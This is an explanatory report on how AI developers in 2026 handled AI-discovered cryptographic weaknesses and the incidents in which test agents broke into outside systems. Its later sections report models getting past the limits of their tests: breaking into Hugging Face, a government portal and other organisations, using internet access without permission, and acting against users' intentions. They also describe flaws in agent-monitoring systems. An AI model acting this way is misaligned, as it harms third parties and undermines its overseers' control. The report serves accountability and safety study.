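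Both developers decided for themselves who qualified for access. Anthropic's method protects better against misuse because outsiders cannot jailbreak a model they cannot reach. But it also shuts out defenders who are not partners, such as a hospital or a small software project. OpenAI's method lets far more people use Astra for ordinary work, but it depends on refusals and filters. Testers had found ways past early versions of OpenAI's biological filters. Anthropic was slower to widen access. In late July, the blog Cryptography Engineering described Mythos as still unreleased, and in December CzechCrunch's *Může AI roztavit internet?* described Mythos Preview as still withheld from the general public.

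The practice predates both models. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, then released it in full nine months later when the harms the company feared had not appeared. Jack Clark, who managed OpenAI's communications about that decision, later co-founded Anthropic and may have brought the idea there.

By the autumn of 2026, two leading American developers were practising staged access, each on its own terms, but it was not general practice. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that this makes limits on access futile, and that any American lead is now only a few months.

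This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions for years. But a few months of restricted access can help if defenders use the time to fix flaws, so the value of staged access depends on how fast they can fix them.

Software maintainers can sometimes patch flaws quickly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* describes two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the web. Researchers at the security firm Calif found them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found them separately. PHP's maintainers issued emergency patches on October 21. Attempts to exploit the flaws surged, and some organisations took their sites offline. Withholding Astra's cyber functions could not have prevented the discovery, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was already capable of finding the flaws.

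### HAWK, an easy case of disclosure

Computer-security researchers already had a custom for handling such discoveries, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers in private, and they agree on a publication date. The maintainers prepare a patch, and the researcher publishes once users can install it. If the maintainers do nothing, the researcher publishes anyway after a set period, which gives the maintainers a reason to hurry. The custom depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw and on users being able to install the fix soon afterwards.

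Anthropic followed this custom when Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature schemes now in use, and HAWK's designers meant it to resist such attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, had asked for such schemes in 2022. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third.

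Mythos found the weakness in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One rated the central idea infeasible, another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they reached the same conclusion.

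HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they didn't know whether anyone could. Mythos found such a symmetry. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes Cryptography Engineering, was particularly concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools, so other people with a capable model might have found it too.

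HAWK-256 is the smallest version of HAWK, deliberately weakened and offered by the designers as a challenge. The estimated work needed to recover a secret key for it fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that this brought the attack within reach of a single server running for a few hours. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) reports that the larger HAWK-512 fell from a target of 128 bits of security to at most 108, and perhaps to 81. Each bit doubles the work, so even at 81 bits an attacker would need about 130,000 times as much work as the original estimate for HAWK-256.

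Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The estimates for these two sizes fall by somewhat less than half, but the loss was still enough to make the scheme no longer viable. Doubling the key size could have restored the lost security, but it would have removed much of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June that it had found an attack on the scheme, and gave advance copies of its results to the US government and industry partners. It announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list on July 28, when it published the results. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process. No deployed system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

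Disclosing the HAWK attack was simpler than most disclosures, because one team was responsible for the scheme, it had no users, and anyone could run Anthropic's code and see that it recovered keys. A second result, published the same day, was much harder to check. Mythos had improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version Mythos studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works when there are only seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still impractical, since an attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

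Mythos took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green calls such checking the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look right than results that are right. This complicates disclosure, because a company that warns people before checking its result may cause alarm over nothing, but checking first gives others time to find the same weakness.

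In July, about four months before the next test, Anthropic raised the harder problem of what researchers should do if a model broke encryption already in use. It wrote that academics, governments and companies would have to work out the answer together.

### The lattice papers

In November, Anthropic had results about encryption already in use. NIST approved two standards in 2024 to replace methods that quantum computers may break. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that one, ML-KEM, helps two computers agree on a secret key, while the other, ML-DSA, creates and checks digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them faster than unstructured ones but may give an attacker something to exploit.

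On November 16, Anthropic sent several cryptographers the results that unreleased Claude models had found, and it published four papers on them on November 30. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses.

To illustrate the distinction, suppose that each block in the lattice has size *n*, that the older method takes 2 to the power of *n*/2 steps, and that the new one takes *n* to the power of 20 log₂ *n*. The constants are invented, but the number of steps for the new method has the same general form as in the paper.

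| Block size *n* | Older method, steps | New method, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |

The new method is better at large enough block sizes because the computation it needs grows more slowly, but at a block size of 256 it is far worse. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of either standard.

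The three other papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. The main one lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, although Anthropic still considered both standards among the strongest available. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reprinted the full announcement, in which the company said it had tried and failed to extend the attack to widely used systems.

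The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) appeared in public on November 29, the day before Anthropic published. Its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, include academic and industry cryptographers from the United States, Europe and Asia. Its stated purpose is to advise on disclosing weaknesses, informing those affected, and preparing systems to survive them. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group had not explained how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

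The group is the closest thing to a shared institution for this threat, but cryptographers formed it, and AI developers do not have to submit anything to it. Anthropic had chosen to send the papers to several of its members, and their assessment gave the public an independent opinion on the same night as the results.

The two weeks before publication went less well. Researchers in the field learned of the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), and rumours followed. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's website. More than 1.9 million people had viewed the post by midday, The Block reported, and some took it as a sign that Anthropic was about to announce a breakthrough. Weis replied that the group was independent and that his post was not a hint. Elon Musk wrote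 that he too had heard that a leading AI company had broken RSA, an older encryption method that protects much of the internet, but nobody had broken it.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who received an advance copy, publicly reassured owners of the main cryptocurrencies before the papers came out. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had left that reassurance to "random folks like me". Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to have kept such a harmless result secret for so long, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

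Their criticism is fair for this result, but reviewers needed time to establish that it was harmless. Anthropic might have prevented much of the alarm by saying early that it knew of no danger to systems in use. But if a company gives such reassurance whenever it can, it will cause panic the first time it stays silent.

The announcement also advertised what Anthropic's unreleased models could do. CzechCrunch reported that the company's shares had risen 15.5%, although other news about Anthropic came out the same day. Developers that can profit from a frightening discovery have a reason to present it dramatically, which makes prompt outside assessment more valuable.

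### Search for weaknesses, or stop looking

The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption. CzechCrunch dates the message to November 12. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and do more damage than the PHP flaws. He also told researchers to avoid lattices, among other subjects. The Free Press Journal adds that OpenAI limited knowledge of its encryption research to people who needed it, but did not stop the work entirely. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed any of this.

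Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the same new threat in nearly opposite ways within a month. Anthropic looked for weaknesses and published the results it judged most important, while OpenAI limited who could look for them. Each company chose its own response, and the two do not appear to have discussed a common rule.

Anthropic's approach is based on the assumption that a weakness is likely to come out eventually, so defenders should learn of it first. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that people with the best models should be encouraged to try to break encryption, because only such attempts could make it more trustworthy. OpenAI's approach gives more weight to the danger of the discovery itself. A working method for breaking encryption would be extremely valuable to a thief, and researchers who found one could not unlearn it.

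Restraint by one company would only slightly reduce the chance that a weakness is discovered. If each of four developers independently has a 20% chance of finding an existing weakness in a given year, the chance that at least one finds it is about 59%. If one developer stops looking, the chance falls to about 49%. Independent researchers using open-weight models would make this reduction even smaller. A company that stops looking may also lose the opportunity to warn people before someone less scrupulous finds the weakness.

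Mathematics is also hard to separate from encryption. CIRG mentions another set of recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster in theory than earlier ones. They draw on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much computation certain logic problems require. So even if OpenAI forbade its staff to ask about encryption, it could still produce a theorem that other people use to attack encryption.

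### Access for cryptographers, and attacks that fail

In a November 20 op-ed that The Block summarised, Chris Peikert, a lattice specialist and CIRG member, had instead called on AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Ten days later, CIRG similarly asked developers to say what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each.

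Failed attacks are informative because cryptographers trust a cipher more after serious attempts to break it fail. Suppose they put the chance of a serious weakness in a scheme at 20%, and that a model working for a month would have a 50% chance of finding the weakness if it exists. If the model finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to about 11%. If the model made only a brief attempt, with a 5% chance of finding an existing weakness, the chance falls only to about 19%. Cryptographers can therefore learn little from a failure if the company doesn't describe the effort. Aumasson thought Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack on AES was perhaps more significant than the improved attack it found.

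Developers would have to overcome some reluctance to publish this information, because competitors would learn what the developers' models cannot do. People would also notice omissions. If a company reported on nine ciphers and left out a tenth, they would wonder about the tenth. People had already begun to draw such inferences. In an October article asking whether AI could break encryption, Birch repeated an observation that cryptography was missing from a list of 376 mathematics papers by OpenAI.

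Peikert's request for access conflicts with the restrictions described earlier, because developers are least willing to share the models that are best at finding weaknesses. Green wrote in July that he had neither access to Mythos nor $100,000 to spend, although he had questioned at least one unreleased model. A vetted-access programme could include academic cryptographers as easily as security firms. Those cryptographers could check a model's claims much faster than Anthropic's researchers, who spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to verify the AES attack.

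### Why a custom for software suits mathematics badly

Software usually has maintainers who can fix a reported flaw. Calif and Wiz, for example, could report the PHP flaws to the maintainers, who could then issue a patch. A widely used cipher may have a standards body responsible for it, but thousands of companies have built it into browsers, bank systems, cars and medical devices, and a researcher cannot warn all of them in confidence. The standards body also cannot fix the cipher with a small patch, since users may have to switch to a different mathematical method.

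Switching to new encryption methods takes years. MeriTalk reports that US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. When devices and applications come with their own encryption, organisations have to update each one separately. Researchers often wait weeks or months before publishing a software flaw, but keeping one secret for four years is unrealistic when several companies have models that might find the same weakness.

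New encryption also doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to read later. A patch for PHP protects a website from future attacks, but if a bank replaces a broken cipher in 2030, a foreign intelligence service can still read the bank's messages it recorded in 2026.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Software maintainers can often confirm a flaw by reproducing it on their own machines, but checking a mathematical argument of several hundred pages takes a number of specialists. If each of 20 reviewers has a 2% chance of accidentally revealing something, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will. Even a vague rumour can help an attacker who has a capable model, by suggesting which cipher to investigate.

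Publishing a flaw can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. Someone who hears that AI has weakened post-quantum encryption may postpone adopting it and keep using RSA. CIRG recommended continuing the transition because breaking the older systems takes far fewer quantum resources than the new attack does. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the same advice.

Users can do much of the work before anyone finds a serious weakness. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that a message stays protected if one of them fails, and systems that let an organisation replace a scheme quickly. It also urged NIST and similar bodies to standardise more kinds of encryption, even less efficient ones, so that users have alternatives. If a researcher then found a practical attack, users would have a repair available, so publishing the attack would be far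 less risky and closer to disclosing a software flaw.

### A common position on the remedy

On December 2, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). They supported new US government guidance that urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible, and said they were helping others make the change. Meta and xAI did not sign.

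The government issued its guidance the same day, so officials and companies presumably prepared the two statements together. The signatories had little reason to disagree, because customers will do most of the migration and some of the companies sell services that help them do it. The companies set no deadline for their own products and made no promise about the questions on which Anthropic and OpenAI had differed, such as which weaknesses to look for, whom to tell and when to publish.

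The NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices stated that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use. That wording does not rule out a narrow or more distant threat. According to CNA, administration officials and companies that had signed the White House's AI accord repeated the assessment on December 3. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA, in a separate release, called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat".

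It is also unclear which discoveries the agencies meant. They referred to American companies, in the plural, that had disclosed findings affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days earlier, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) pointed out that the warning might not refer to them, and that the NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Other developers may have told the government about weaknesses they have not published. A few hours before the lattice papers appeared, two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies.

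## How companies responded when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. By August 5, Anthropic and Meta had announced break-ins by their own models, and OpenAI had announced further cases. All of these happened during cybersecurity tests, which developers run with a model's usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI's agents also got into the Australian government's Medicare portal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes the Australian case in a series of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

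Developers already knew that their agents sometimes misbehaved. In May, METR published a report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had given METR their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The summer's break-ins affected outsiders, so each company also had to decide whom to tell and how soon.

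### Who found out, and who told the public

The table covers the incidents that became public in July and early August.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | July 23–24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
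| OpenAI model on an unnamed website | Before July 29 | July 29 | August 4 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in a British government test | July 25–28 | August 3 (OpenAI) | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI |
| Meta model at an unnamed service | Before August 5 | When its testing contractor told it | August 5 | The Information, then Meta |

OpenAI took the least time to publish once it understood what had happened, telling Hugging Face on July 20 and the public a day later. But it had little choice. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police and announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI was slower to recognise its own part. According to Willison's timeline, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 about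 the attack, apparently without suspecting its own agents.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI disclosed that around May 26 one of its teams had seen agents use the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline, but resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. The company conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

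Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for about three months, until the company searched its own records. It began the search two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not detected anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of voluntary openness than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's announcement had prompted the search.

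Meta confirmed its incident on August 5, the same day The Information reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta may have been preparing an announcement anyway, since it promised a full account once it had the facts.

Government testers were almost as slow to pass on information. The UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until August 3, according to OpenAI (2026). The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. Anthropic later acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's testing.

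OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident within 72 hours of identifying it, which would have met the limit in New York's RAISE Act if that limit had applied to public announcements and had run from identification. Anthropic took six days, as did OpenAI for the unnamed website. Such a deadline would not speed up disclosure of incidents that a company has not noticed, which accounted for the longest delays.

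The companies also differed in how much they explained. On July 24, three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI's 37-page technical report came out a month later, with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). They therefore could not assess how OpenAI had handled the warnings in May and June, or what it did after discovering the attack.

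Anthropic changed its explanation as it investigated. On July 30 it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the test's setup was more to blame than the models' behaviour. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of "misalignment of this severity" from its pre-release checks, and said it had added tests for the behaviour. A company that announces an incident quickly will get some of it wrong, so later corrections matter as much as the first announcement.

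### One contractor, three companies

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems, OpenAI's into an unnamed website and Meta's into an unnamed service. All of these incidents began in test environments run by one contractor, Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up that simulates computer networks for AI models to attack. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that the same fault in Irregular's test environment led to all three developers' incidents. The models had internet access that they were not supposed to have.

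When developers share a contractor, one mistake can affect several of them at once. Suppose a contractor has a 10% chance of making such a mistake in a given year. If three developers each use a different contractor, the chance that all three are affected that year is 0.1%. If they share one, it is 10%, although the average number of affected developers is 0.3 a year in both cases. Several developers rely on SecureBio for advice about biological weapons, which creates a similar risk.

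On the other hand, a shared contractor can warn all its customers about a problem that one of them finds. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI, and it also notified Meta. OpenAI's July 21 disclosure had led Anthropic to search its records, and that search probably led to the discovery of a second incident at OpenAI. Three rivals learned of a common weakness within about two weeks without having to inform each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers this kind of warning, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account mentions using it.

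The developers described the contractor's part differently. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and wrote that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic's approach is safer for a customer, because a developer that leaves containment to a supplier has no second check when the supplier makes a mistake.

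After these incidents, companies began to develop common practices. Irregular started writing a guide to running cybersecurity tests safely, and OpenAI agreed to take part. OpenAI also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to improve shared practices for dangerous tests. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records, as it had done. Participation was voluntary, and none of these proposals set a deadline for adopting particular controls.

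### Pauses and a shelved release

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described the changes the company had made since then. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also suspended for several weeks its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. According to OODA Loop, some environments stayed closed until staff reviewed them or updated their monitoring.

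OpenAI first tightened controls on its research computers, which it said would slow its work. It also reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved in the attack (OpenAI, 2026). On August 18, the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold longer, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety work.

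The two training pauses look like parallel measures. Anthropic was the second developer to reveal a pause, as Nolan (2026) noted, but it paused in the weeks after its July incidents, so it may have started before OpenAI announced its own. Each company also had reason to pause briefly even if its rivals carried on, because a developer whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems risks a lawsuit, or worse, if it happens again.

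Neither company could have relied on the other's pause when deciding whether to pause its own work. Anthropic announced its training pause after most of the training had resumed, too late to help in an assurance game, where each side is willing to pause if it expects the other to do the same. Announcing a pause afterwards may make the next one more credible, but outsiders still had to rely on the companies' own accounts of how much work had stopped.

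After the incident at Irregular, OpenAI promised to review its outside testing but did not announce a general halt like Anthropic's. Irregular had already suspended the tests concerned. A general halt also has a safety drawback, because a developer learns less about its next model while testing is stopped. Reuters reported on August 31 that Anthropic had resumed outside testing with new safeguards.

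OpenAI went further after another incident in a training run on September 20. It said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported on September 28, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

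Shelving a finished model costs a company more than a two-week pause, because customers can buy a rival's product in the meantime. No developer other than OpenAI appears to have withdrawn a planned release over the same fault. The closest case was Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI had caused the most serious incident and so had more to lose than its rivals from another, which helps to explain why it accepted the larger cost.

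### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders had no way to confirm that the pauses and new controls were working, so developers invited in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal models, data or staff. Earlier arrangements had been much more restricted. According to METR (2026), when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model through an API, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

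From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. They found flaws in the system, and OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

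In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in mid-October. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

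Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and so far only METR has the highest. SecureBio has the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, which has direct experience of an attack by AI agents and could become an evaluator.

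OpenAI named four assessors on November 16: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, which develops ways to examine models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. The table compares their terms with Anthropic's. The details of OpenAI's programme come mainly from announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company and assessor | Scope | Staff and internal data | Publication |
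|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access like that of risk teams; staff encouraged to share information | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | More limited | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer; six people for four months | Approved staff; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
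| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records for that run | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Approved researchers, selected models and test results | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |

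Altman promised embedded assessment after Anthropic had proposed it, so OpenAI copied the measure. As with the written safety policies, OpenAI adopted the general idea but implemented it differently. METR can examine Anthropic's conduct, including how it handles incidents, whereas each of OpenAI's assessors has a defined technical task, and thezvi points out that none is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

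Anthropic's terms came partly from bargaining. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open during them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own conditions, which included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. A reputable evaluator can refuse poor terms only if the developer cannot easily replace it with a less demanding one.

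### What "employee-like access" means

Many safety researchers objected that OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. Von Arx noted that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

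These restrictions matter because staff can point assessors to problems the assessors would not have thought to look for. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers can then suspect that something is missing, but they cannot tell whether it was serious.

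The restrictions looked worse because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, reportedly over how they had shared information with outsiders. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the reviewers. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". The published terms support the researchers' main complaint, though all three are in a dispute with OpenAI. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to speak openly to an assessor.

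Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved lists. The first point is correct but does not answer the criticism. Altman's own phrase set the standard at what an employee can see, and Anthropic had agreed to something close to that a month earlier with one of the same assessors.

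Security is a better argument for caution. METR now works inside two rival companies, and either could lose valuable secrets if METR's staff were careless or moved to a competitor. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key to its account for public models, though METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. This risk justifies protecting model designs and checking what information leaves the company, but it is less clear why OpenAI would need to know which employees are talking to an assessor.

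Even full access has limits. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic had itself compared its programme to bank supervision. In its July review, only six of the 141,006 runs contained a break-in, so an assessor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one.

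Assessors therefore rely on AI to read most of the material. During the Hugging Face review, METR and Redwood had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the reviewers, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More evaluators and time would help with this problem, which better access alone cannot solve.

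Independence also depends on money. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but acknowledges that companies give it access and free use of their models. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need developers' fees to operate, though it still needs their permission for access. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, and the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's researchers.

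### Investigations, bills and a lawsuit

Officials began applying pressure within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, mostly to OpenAI. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in late July, Senator Maria Cantwell asked about the incident and the need for federal testing. In early August, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). METR's president testified to the Senate at the end of that month.

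House members proposed two bills in response. One, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other, from a bipartisan group of six, would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Developers would have to use an auditor accredited by the Commerce Department, though they might still choose which one.

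An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. A court has yet to test these allegations. OpenAI announced its four assessors at about the same time and said they also supported its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which calls for independent assessments. It had been negotiating the terms for some time, so the lawsuit probably did not prompt the programme.

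The pressure could encourage or discourage disclosure. A company that expects investigators to obtain its records has a reason to publish first and explain itself. But OpenAI's technical report described, with dates, warnings the company had missed, which is useful to anyone suing it. Another developer's lawyers may advise against writing such an account, or even against searching old test records. The victims in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing, and the next company in that position may stay silent because it knows what happened to OpenAI.

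According to Common Dreams, two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, complained that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can compel evidence. Such a body could have asked about May and June as well as the week OpenAI selected, and could have brought in METR as an expert on terms OpenAI did not set.

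## The White House accord and the planned standards body

Embedded assessors work under contracts between one developer and one evaluator, so the terms differ from company to company. In the autumn of 2026, the leading American developers also made some shared promises. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body to write industry standards. The US government had already been testing some developers' models by agreement for two years.

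### Government testing before release

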